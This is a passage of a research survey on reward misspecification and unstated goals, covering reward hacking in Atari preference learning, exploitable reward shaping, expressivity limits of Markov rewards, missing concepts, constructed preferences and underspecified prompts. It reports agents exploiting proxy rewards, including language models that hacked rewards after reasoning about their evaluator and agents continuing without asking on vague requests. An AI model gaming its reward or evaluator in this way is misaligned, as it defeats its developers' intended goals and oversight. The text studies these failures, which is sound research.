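In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key needed to complete the level. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play the game using learned rewards, and one agent stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to conflation. The agent received the learned reward for being on the top rung, where it could remain indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

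The case is weaker evidence about human beliefs than it looks. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The labels behind the frozen models appear to have come from a program that compared clips by game score, without predicting what would happen after each clip. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the hacking to imprecise timing in the learned rewards. If the reward model gave credit slightly too early, the agent could collect it on the ladder without fetching the key. When new labels kept arriving during training, annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common.

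The same study has better evidence from its human annotators, contractors who compared clips of about 1.7 seconds and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, they still prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, which sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to encourage exploration, but it produced "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behaviour.

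### Learning reward and value separately

If people's choices depend on both reward and value, a learner can estimate the two together. Marklund and Van Roy put the bootstrapped return into the logistic formula, fit the reward r and the value V to the choices, and train the policy on r alone.

Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and the robot loses 1 point of reward for each step. The person compares two clips. In one, the robot takes a single step left, away from the treasure. In the other, it takes two steps towards the treasure. If the person believes the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge, which is near the treasure, they may prefer the step left. If the edges don't connect and the learner assumes the person knows this, it will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge. A learner that fits V separately can instead infer that the person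 only thought the left edge was a good place to start from.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions:

- Some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures.
- The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must imagine both futures by the same rules, and the imagined effect of the clip must fade in the long run.

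In that case, whenever r and V together reproduce all of the person's preferences between clips, r expresses the person's real goal, even if the imagined rules are false.

They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward from both sets of choices, but even on this small grid it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing only clips that ended in the same square sped up learning, because the values then cancelled out.

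Whether the method would work with real people depends on how they choose. It still works if they judge clips only by the rewards inside them, since V can be zero everywhere, but it can fail if they judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment. Regret fits the grid-world data from Knox and colleagues better than the standard formula does, but those data don't settle this question. In a task without chance, regret and the bootstrapped return predict the same choice whenever two clips start in the same state and the person's values are correct.

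### Shaping a reward by hand

Designers often add rewards for steps towards the final goal, because a reward that comes only when the task is done gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. This is called *reward shaping*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

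Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical example. The reward is −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time. With no discounting or time limit, this eventually earns more than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back solves the problem, because going back and forth then loses 2, as it did under the original rewards.

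The general rule comes from the paper that Klassen's slides explain, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for going from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, with matching discounts, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, this result requires that the task is certain to end and that the final state has a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore has to know something about the environment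 to be sure the reward is safe.

In the mop example, the rule means rewarding a change in whether the robot is holding the mop, instead of the time it spends holding it. The faulty proxy adds 6 to the true reward for every step the robot holds the mop. A shaped reward could instead add 6 when the robot picks up the mop and subtract 6 when it puts it down. The robot would then again receive −1 for each step it stands still with the mop.

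This also explains why a different mistake can be harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learner that treats an action's *advantage* as its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. Up to a constant, it equals the true reward plus the expected change in value, so it works like a shaped reward with V\* as the potential. In the three-state example, the advantage is −1.97 for holding on to the mop and 0 for moving on. Using a perfectly learned advantage as the reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, but Marklund and colleagues report that approximate versions led to poor results in that study's experiments.

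### What experts write

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people, mostly doctoral students, design a reward. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

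A reward function for this task was four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants shaped their rewards instead.

- **Invalid specifications:** 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task for at least some positions of the food and water. When the two were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions were valid.
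- **Overfitting:** 22 participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

The most common habit, seen in 83% of participants, was to rank the four states by how good they seemed. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, then gave a reward of 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water and never look for food. That participant still gave the state 0.5, and the submission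 failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

This was one artificial task with a short deadline, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that at least 13 used shaping, rewarding behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. Rewarding a car for not changing lanes would discourage it from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. In one racing study, the researchers noticed that their cars took worse lines through the track because the reward kept them in the middle.

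The reviewers studied ten of the papers more closely, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. The reviewers could estimate scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked.

Too small a penalty for crashing would also produce that last result, so shaping may not be the cause. Some designers might defend a small penalty because an agent penalized too heavily for crashes early in training may learn never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves.

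### When rewarding useful steps only speeds learning

Potential-based shaping rewards useful steps in a way that merely speeds learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the learner's initial estimates. The designer's beliefs therefore influence the system's initial estimates, and experience can later correct them.

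Other kinds of shaping can be harmless too, depending on the environment. Suppose ε in the three-state example is 0.1 instead of 0.01. A cycle then takes 12 steps on average, and completing it earns 8.75 a step on the faulty proxy, compared with 5 for holding the mop, so the same proxy now leads to the right policy. With M at 100, this happens whenever ε is above about 0.053. In the task with food and water, earlier researchers found that the best-performing reward function gave some credit for quenching thirst. In Beamrider, another of the Atari games, human feedback worked better than labels based on the true score, probably because the annotators were shaping the reward without meaning to.

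Trial and error catches many of the worst cases. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that designers had probably noticed and removed them. Trial and error is worse at catching a reward that speeds up early learning but lowers the best performance the system can reach, because the designer sees faster progress and has no better policy to compare it with. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps the system learn. The designer can then train on the second and judge the result by the first.

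## Goals that people cannot put into words

The people who designed rewards for the hungry, thirsty agent could read their goal in a sentence. Many goals cannot be conveyed so easily, for different reasons that discussions of AI often conflate. The owner of a household robot may recognize a homely room but be unable to say what makes it homely. They may have a clear wish, such as keeping coffee away from the laptop, that the robot has no concept for. They may want a ghost to be happy, though ghosts may not exist. Or they may have no opinion about how the bookshelf should look until the robot asks. Photographs of homely rooms would help a robot learn what "homely" means, but no examples can show it a preference that the owner hasn't formed yet.

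### Recognising an outcome without being able to describe it

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, a cyclist can balance without knowing how, or with an entirely wrong idea of how. Polanyi argued that we know the details of a skill or a face only by relying on them while we attend to the whole. Attending to the details themselves spoils the performance, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball.

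People can recognise faces that they cannot fully describe. The British police once had a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about.

Polanyi granted that motion studies can reveal how a cyclist balances, but replied that the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study. He also granted that teachers pass on skills, but argued that their instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to supply what the teacher couldn't say. An AI system that learns from examples has to fill the same gap. Its owner can point to homely rooms, but the system has to work out what they have in common.

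Comparisons therefore suit tacit goals well, and Christiano and colleagues used them to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But the system may fill in what people leave unsaid differently from how a person would, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. People's tacit judgements can also differ. The two raters of the BIRD clips agreed less on naturalness than on completion.

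People could state some of what they leave unsaid, though. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati accepts Polanyi's point about tasks such as recognising faces, but objects to making machines relearn from data what people could tell them. He cites a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle has simple rules.

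*Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) discusses asking a robot to fetch something "without waking the baby". Anyone can put that condition into words, but the robot's owner may not think to mention it, because most people who see a sleeping baby don't need to be told. Leahy and Siu add that experts describe the lower-level parts of a task less fully as those parts become automatic. They recommend watching experts at work as well as interviewing them, though they have yet to test their method on real design projects.

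### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even a goal that someone can state exactly may be impossible to express as a reward function. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible courses of events. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

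Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In a household version, a robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, and can vacuum or mop in each. The owner wants it to always vacuum one room and always mop the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which.

Let k_v and k_m be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the kitchen, and h_v and h_m the rewards for the hall. Over one round of both rooms,

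(k_v + h_m) + (k_m + h_v) = (k_v + h_v) + (k_m + h_m)

The left side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the returns of the two unacceptable ones, vacuuming everything and mopping everything. Both sides contain the same four rewards, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest return, all four policies tie. Discounting doesn't change this, because the robot reaches each room at the same times whichever tool it uses.

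A robot that must always move in the same direction across a grid has the same difficulty, because its current square doesn't show which way it was going before. A reward that depends on the past can solve both problems. For example, the owner could give 1 point whenever the robot uses a different tool from the one it used in the previous room. Abel and colleagues left such rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from them becomes hard.

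Abel and colleagues also found these failures in randomly generated sets of acceptable policies. They used small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets containing very different policies were the hardest to express. Abel and colleagues gave an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The procedure requires an exact description of the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

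The limit often does little harm. The owner in the example could reward only vacuuming the kitchen and mopping the hall, and the robot would behave acceptably. But that reward can't convey that mopping the kitchen and vacuuming the hall would be just as good, which would be useful to know if the robot later found the hall carpeted. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks closer to everyday wishes, in which a person has several objectives, wants to avoid risk, or cares about what the robot could do as well as what it does. It derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express these tasks.

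### Concepts that the robot lacks

A reward can also fail because the robot lacks a concept that the reward depends on. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a person attends to in a task, φ_H, from what the robot's software picks out, φ_R. The person judges behaviour by φ_H, but the robot interprets those judgements as though they were about φ_R.

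Suppose a robot carrying coffee compares routes by only two features, their length and the tilt of the mug. The direct route is 2 metres long and passes over a laptop. The owner prefers a 3-metre detour that avoids it. If the tilt is the same on both routes, the robot can detect only the difference in length, so it infers that the owner likes long routes. It will then take the longer route even in a room with no laptop.

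Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, warn of this mistake, in which a system explains a person's input with concepts it already has when it should look for a new one. They suggest that the system always keep some uncertainty about its explanation. More feedback may not expose the error. If the owner prefers the direct route whenever the laptop is elsewhere, and the two situations are equally common, route length no longer predicts the owner's choices, and the owner seems to choose at random. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) treats distinguishing a missing feature from human error as an open problem. The distinction matters because a robot should discount a careless choice but investigate one that depends on a feature it lacks.

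Bobu and colleagues turn the mismatch into a quantity that a designer could try to maximise:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

The sum runs over situations. F is the linear conversion that comes closest to reproducing the person's features from the robot's, and λ sets the penalty for extra features. No conversion can recover the distance to the laptop from length and tilt, so the coffee robot does badly. A raw camera image probably contains that distance, but it has so many features that the robot would need a lot of varied data to learn which ones matter. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structured representations align better with people's but always require more human effort.

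*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns a missing concept from its user. In a simplified version of Minecraft, an agent had to deliver a ladder. It could build one from a plank, or enter a storage area and repair a broken one. The user wanted it to stay out of the storage area, but the agent worked from images and had no concept of a storage area.

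The system learns the concept by showing the user situations and asking whether the agent is in the storage area. The user also tells the system that the agent can pick up a broken ladder only in that area. The system finds moments when the agent picked one up, and asks about those and similar situations. Asking about random situations would waste most of the questions, because few would show the agent in the storage area. The system can then train the agent to avoid the area, and later users can refer to the same concept. The method depends on the user knowing such a useful fact, and Soni and colleagues tested it only in this game.

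### Concepts with no clear counterpart in the world

In his essay *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what it would mean to satisfy someone's values when their concepts, unlike "storage area", may not refer to anything.

1. People care about the state of the world, including parts they will never see. Someone may want a stranger to be happy.
2. Nobody can observe or think through the whole world, so people care about things they will never know.
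3. Things that look the same may differ in ways that matter. A smile may be a grimace.
4. People care mostly about things like other people, trees and cars. These are latent variables, which a person infers from what they see and hear.
5. A person's model of the world may be wrong, so some of its latent variables may correspond to nothing.
6. People want the things they value to be real. Convincing someone that the stranger is happy doesn't make the stranger happy.

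Point 6 implies that an AI system should change the world and not just the person's opinion of it. But points 4 and 5 imply that what the person values has a definition only inside their own model. Wentworth idealises the person as someone who picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

E_M[u(X) | a]

where M is the person's model and X stands for the variables in it. The utility u takes those variables as its inputs. Asking whether u is "actually" high is then what programmers call a type error, like asking for the square root of a word, unless someone can say which parts of the world correspond to X.

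Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to really be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI system can reasonably do nothing about this value when it matters little to the person. Doing nothing is less satisfactory if the person keeps promises and looks after relatives for the sake of their ancestors' ghosts, and doesn't know what they would care about without the ghosts. A system that adopts the person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that the person's values refer to.

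This is a deeper problem than the false beliefs that Lang and colleagues analysed. In their analysis, the evaluator and learner had the same list of possible runs, so the learner could often correct for a mistaken belief. If the evaluator believes in ghosts and the learner doesn't, their lists differ. Watching what people do isn't enough to learn their goals either, because their choices depend on their estimates and reveal nothing about how much they value things their choices can't affect.

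Wentworth thinks some concepts, unlike "ghost", correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one reveals something about the others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. He asks how to tell which concepts correspond to something, and to what.

An earlier paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), tried to answer part of that question. It considers an agent whose goal refers to its *ontology*, the states and objects in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer be defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. After it learns quantum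 physics, its model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and then applying the old utility function. His program looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent at first thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five.

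| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as hoped. If its goal had been the old position 3, the new position 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle position about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also always produces a translation, even when there may be nothing sensible to translate. If the old model has ghosts and the new one does not, the method would have to give every state in the new model some probability of being a state with happy ghosts, although it may no longer make sense to ask whether ghosts are happy.

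### Preferences that form when someone asks

Wentworth and de Blanc both assume a utility function that already exists and only needs translating. Research on decision-making gives reason to doubt this. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes studies in which people gave systematically different answers to equivalent questions about what they prefer. In a *preference reversal*, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, people choose A over B but give B the higher value when they put a number on each. Simon (2008) reports that psychologists describe forming a preference as more like architecture than archaeology.

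Suppose the robot's owner picks bookshelf A over bookshelf B when offered a choice, but gives A a 6 and B an 8 when rating them separately. A reward model fitted to the choices ranks A higher, and one fitted to the ratings ranks B higher. More data of both kinds would only make each model more confident in its ranking. Slovic asks of preferences like these, "in what sense do they exist?" The earlier sections measured every proxy against a true reward, but in such cases the true reward has no single value. The theorems still hold for any true reward a researcher assumes, but someone has to decide which way of asking defines it.

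One reply is that an unstable preference may just be a weak one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) accepts that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that preference can be defensible. Under the logistic formula, 75% means that A's reward is about 1.1 higher than B's. But that person might always want A when guests are coming, which happens three-quarters of the time, and always want B otherwise. A reward model that ignores the context learns the same difference, and a policy that maximises that reward produces A every time.

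Averaging over many answers doesn't remove this kind of error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that corrupting feedback in a targeted way did far more damage than corrupting the same share at random. It also discusses *choice blindness*, in which people don't notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for another, and then justify the choice they didn't make. In earlier experiments, the swap affected people's later choices between faces and how they intended to vote.

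*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing only the wording of the question could shift people's stated preferences and make the learned reward more accurate, though the effect depended on the environment and on the model of how people choose. The study assumes that people have an underlying reward in mind and need help reporting it. That is plausible when an experimenter has explained how a simple task is scored, but less plausible when people are judging how a bookshelf should look.

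Living with a system can form a person's preferences, just as being asked about them can. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system trained to satisfy expressed preferences helps produce the signals it optimises. If a robot keeps arranging its owner's books by colour, the owner may come to like them that way, and the ratings alone would not show whether the robot had served the owner's taste or changed it.

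Not all preferences are arbitrary. Hardly any owner will want the robot to throw out their phone, however it phrases the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* is mainly about ambiguous or value-laden judgements, where people have the least prior basis for an answer.

### Whether understanding the words is enough

Much of this work predates today's language models. One obvious response is that these models solve part of the problem, because people can just tell them what they want. A robot that represents the world with two features can't represent a laptop, but a language model was trained on countless descriptions of laptops, spilt coffee and homely rooms. It can also interpret "vacuum one room and mop the other" without anyone writing a reward.

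The objection is strongest against missing concepts. Soni and colleagues needed labelled examples to teach an agent what a storage area was, but a model trained on both text and images might need only the phrase "storage area". The objection also has some force for tacit goals, since a model may recognise a homely room even if neither it nor the owner can define one. But a model can know what people mean by "ghost" without knowing what a believer in ghosts would want after losing that belief. Better understanding also can't reveal an opinion about bookshelves that the owner hasn't formed.

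A common reply is that understanding a goal is different from being trained towards it. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests, its knowledge of correct programs did not affect the reward. Understanding can also make the problem worse. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, some models hacked only if they could reason about their evaluator.

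But if that is so, conveying the goal and making the system pursue the goal it has understood are separate problems. Someone who accepts that models understand human concepts can't then say the second problem is hard because those concepts are obscure. This rejoinder seems right, and Wentworth partly anticipates it when he says that the conceptual difficulty lies in pointing to the values, not in the values themselves.

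In practice, the two problems remain linked as long as developers use rewards to shape behaviour. Training a robot towards its own concept of a homely room requires some way to score rooms by that concept. If a second model scores them from photographs, the reward again depends on what the camera captures and how that model interprets the image.

### What people leave out of their prompts

A language model can understand every word of a prompt and still miss requirements that nobody wrote down. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models guess what a prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the replies also met the other 10.

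A model counted as guessing an unstated requirement if it met that requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did so in 41.1% of cases overall. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Developers are also most likely to overlook this second kind, since those circumstances may never arise in a few test conversations.

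When a developer switched to a newer version of the same model, it could become worse at meeting requirements the prompt left unstated. In 5.9% of cases, the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement fell by more than 20%. Drops this large were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements dropped by as much as 19% as the list grew. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones were better at inferring unstated requirements and followed long lists more accurately, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

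People leave things out even when they have the full text in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat and conveyed everything only 34% of the time. The annotators already had the words and a settled goal, so an incomplete prompt doesn't by itself show that someone can't put their goal into words.

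In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher had rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these (87%), the final version contained information missing from the first.

| What the first version lacked | Share of the 176 |
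|---|---|
| Scope, such as a period, place or population | 45% |
| Precise terminology | 37% |
| Preferences, such as criteria or format | 33% |

Some questions lacked more than one of these. The 87% doesn't apply to questions in general, because people who were happy with the first answer had no reason to rephrase. The researchers could probably have stated most of the missing details of scope at the start. Missing terminology is closer to a real inability, since a newcomer to a field may not know the term for what they want. The missing preferences are harder to interpret, because the researchers may have had them all along or may have formed them while reading the first answer, and there is no way to tell which from the logs.

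Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. The answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before. A user who checked the sources would therefore find nothing wrong. The agents seldom recognised that something was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking. (How a system might decide when to ask is a matter for a later section.)

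Running a vague prompt several times and comparing the answers often fails to reveal that the prompt is vague. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on short programming problems with details removed. The programs became 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But for 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague problems, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically. These programs all followed the same reading, right or wrong, so comparing them would not show that the description allowed another.

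## Meeting the letter of a specification and missing its aim

A system can do everything a person asked and still not produce what they wanted. Suppose someone tells a banking assistant to pay the £900 rent by the fifth of the month. The account holds £700, and a salary of £2,000 will arrive on the third. The assistant pays on the first. The landlord gets the money on time, but the account goes £200 into overdraft and the bank charges a fee. The instruction was clear and the assistant followed it, but the customer had not specified that the account should stay above zero, which would have been easy to add.

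Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a definition that fits this case. They consider tasks in which every action has a predictable effect, and they describe a situation by listing the facts that are true in it. The person states a goal G_H, which is a set of facts. The real goal G\* contains those facts and perhaps others. If T(π) is the situation that results from plan π, the stated goal is *misaligned* with the real one whenever there is a plan π for which

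T(π) ⊇ G_H but T(π) ⊉ G\*

The plan makes every stated fact true but leaves at least one unstated fact false. The customer's G_H contains "the rent has arrived by the fifth", and G\* adds "the account has never been overdrawn". Paying on the first achieves only G_H, while paying on the third achieves both.

The definition depends on which plans the instruction allows, not on which one the system follows. If the assistant happened to pay on the third, the customer would be satisfied, but the stated goal would still be misaligned. Taken strictly, this makes almost every request misaligned, because someone who asks for tea has not ruled out a plan that makes the tea and floods the kitchen. In practice, the result depends a lot on how the system chooses among the allowed plans. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's own example, a robot looks for the shortest way to make tea, so it uses the nearest leaves,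 which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard.

### Why people leave conditions out

People tend to picture how a system will carry out an instruction, and they leave out whatever that picture makes unnecessary. The bank's customer may not forbid overdrafts because they think the bank refuses payments an account can't cover. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, mention a robot jumping onto a table, which its owner might not forbid because they think it can't happen.

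People also leave out things they want because they assume those things will happen anyway. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues describe a tourist who asks an assistant for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they want to see, but the assistant sends them by metro. Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every path to the goal passes through it. The city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's model of the city, so they see no need to ask for it, but it isn't one in the assistant's model, which includes the metro.

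Some of these problems used to matter less because, as *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out, people often wrote a planning program's model of the world and its goal together, so the goal covered whatever the model could change. When a program learns its model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know everything the model allows, and may also expect the program to interpret the goal with common sense.

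Asking "Is that all you want?" won't reveal the missing conditions. Someone who orders tea from a robot would never think to specify water, because they can't imagine making tea without it. They could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea made without water, but it is hard for the robot to choose which of the many possible questions to ask.

In *Goal Alignment*, the robot uses a plan suggested by the user to work out what the user wants. The user tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and make the tea, not realising that the robot can't climb. The robot can still list what the user expects to be true at the end: there is tea, it came from good leaves, and the robot used a ladder. If the plan would have satisfied the user, this list must include everything they want. The robot therefore looks for another plan that makes the whole list true, and if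 there isn't one, it asks about individual items.

This took an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8 in the tea example. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, after deleting one condition from each goal. In 13 of them, the robot could achieve everything on the list and didn't need to ask anything. In problems about stacking blocks, it still had to ask about nearly every item.

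### What a person expects from a reward

*Expectation Alignment* extends this idea to reward functions and to actions with uncertain effects. Suppose an owner wants the household robot to go from the study to the kitchen without crossing the pale carpet in the living room. The framework has five parts.

1. The *human model* is what the owner believes about the robot's possible actions and their effects. The *robot model* describes how things really work. Neither includes a reward.
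2. The *expectation set* lists how often the owner wants the robot to visit certain states. Each entry consists of a set of states, a relation and a number. The entry ({kitchen}, >, 0) means that the robot must visit the kitchen, and ({living room}, =, 0) means that it must never enter the living room.
3. The *planning function* gives the policies that the owner thinks the robot might choose under a given reward.
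4. A reward is *human-sufficient* if all of those policies would meet every expectation in the human model. An owner would be content with such a reward.
5. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot model breaks at least one expectation there.

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the format can represent any wish about which states a system should visit and how often, though they don't suppose that people have such numbers in mind. A person might still prefer to supply a reward function, because a few lines of code can cover more states than anyone could list.

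The definitions separate two mistakes. The bank's customer has a wrong human model because they are mistaken about what the bank will allow. The designers Booth and colleagues studied had a correct human model, since they knew exactly how the hungry, thirsty agent's grid worked, but many of them made an error in the planning function because they were wrong about which policy their reward would produce. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that the framework does not cover slips such as a typing error in the reward code.

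### The two switches

Earlier sections compared each proxy with a true reward, but Theorem 1 of *Expectation Alignment* challenges the idea that such a reward always exists. It states that a person's model and the robot's can differ in ways that make every human-sufficient reward misspecified.

The proof is an example. A robot can press switch A or switch B. A leads to an unsafe state and B to a safe one, and the robot can do nothing more once it reaches either. Its supervisor expects it to reach the safe state but wrongly believes that A leads there. Let r_A and r_B be the rewards for pressing each switch.

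1. The supervisor is content with a reward only if every policy they expect from the robot presses A.
2. They expect the robot to choose from the policies that are optimal in their model, so pressing A must be optimal there. That requires r_A ≥ r_B.
3. The robot's return depends only on which switch it presses, so pressing A is optimal in the robot model too.
4. In reality, A leads to the unsafe state. An optimal policy therefore breaks both expectations, and the reward is misspecified.

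A reward makes the robot always press B only if r_B > r_A. The supervisor would reject such a reward because, in their model, it leads the robot to the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no single true reward holds in both models and that only the expectations carry over between them. They think this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which infers one true reward from the reward a designer wrote.

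That conclusion goes further than the example supports, because the proof works only if the reward is for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could instead give 1 for reaching the safe state and 0 for reaching the unsafe one, the robot would press the correct switch in either model, and the supervisor's confusion would do no harm. The example shows that rewarding an action as a means to an outcome can fail when the designer is wrong about what the action leads to. Rewarding the outcome itself avoids this problem, but only if the designer can name the outcome and the system can detect it.

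### Working out what to ask

Since the expectation set is hidden, the robot has to reconstruct it. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm assumes that the robot knows the human model, that the owner expects it to follow some optimal policy, and that every expectation is either to visit a state or to avoid it. If the owner is content with the reward, then in the human model no optimal policy enters a state the owner wants the robot to avoid, and every optimal policy visits each state the owner wants it to visit.

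The robot can therefore list the states that no optimal policy visits, which might be forbidden, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which might be goals. Both lists will include states that the owner doesn't care about. The robot then looks for a policy that, in the real environment, avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. If there isn't one, it asks about the states that make this impossible.

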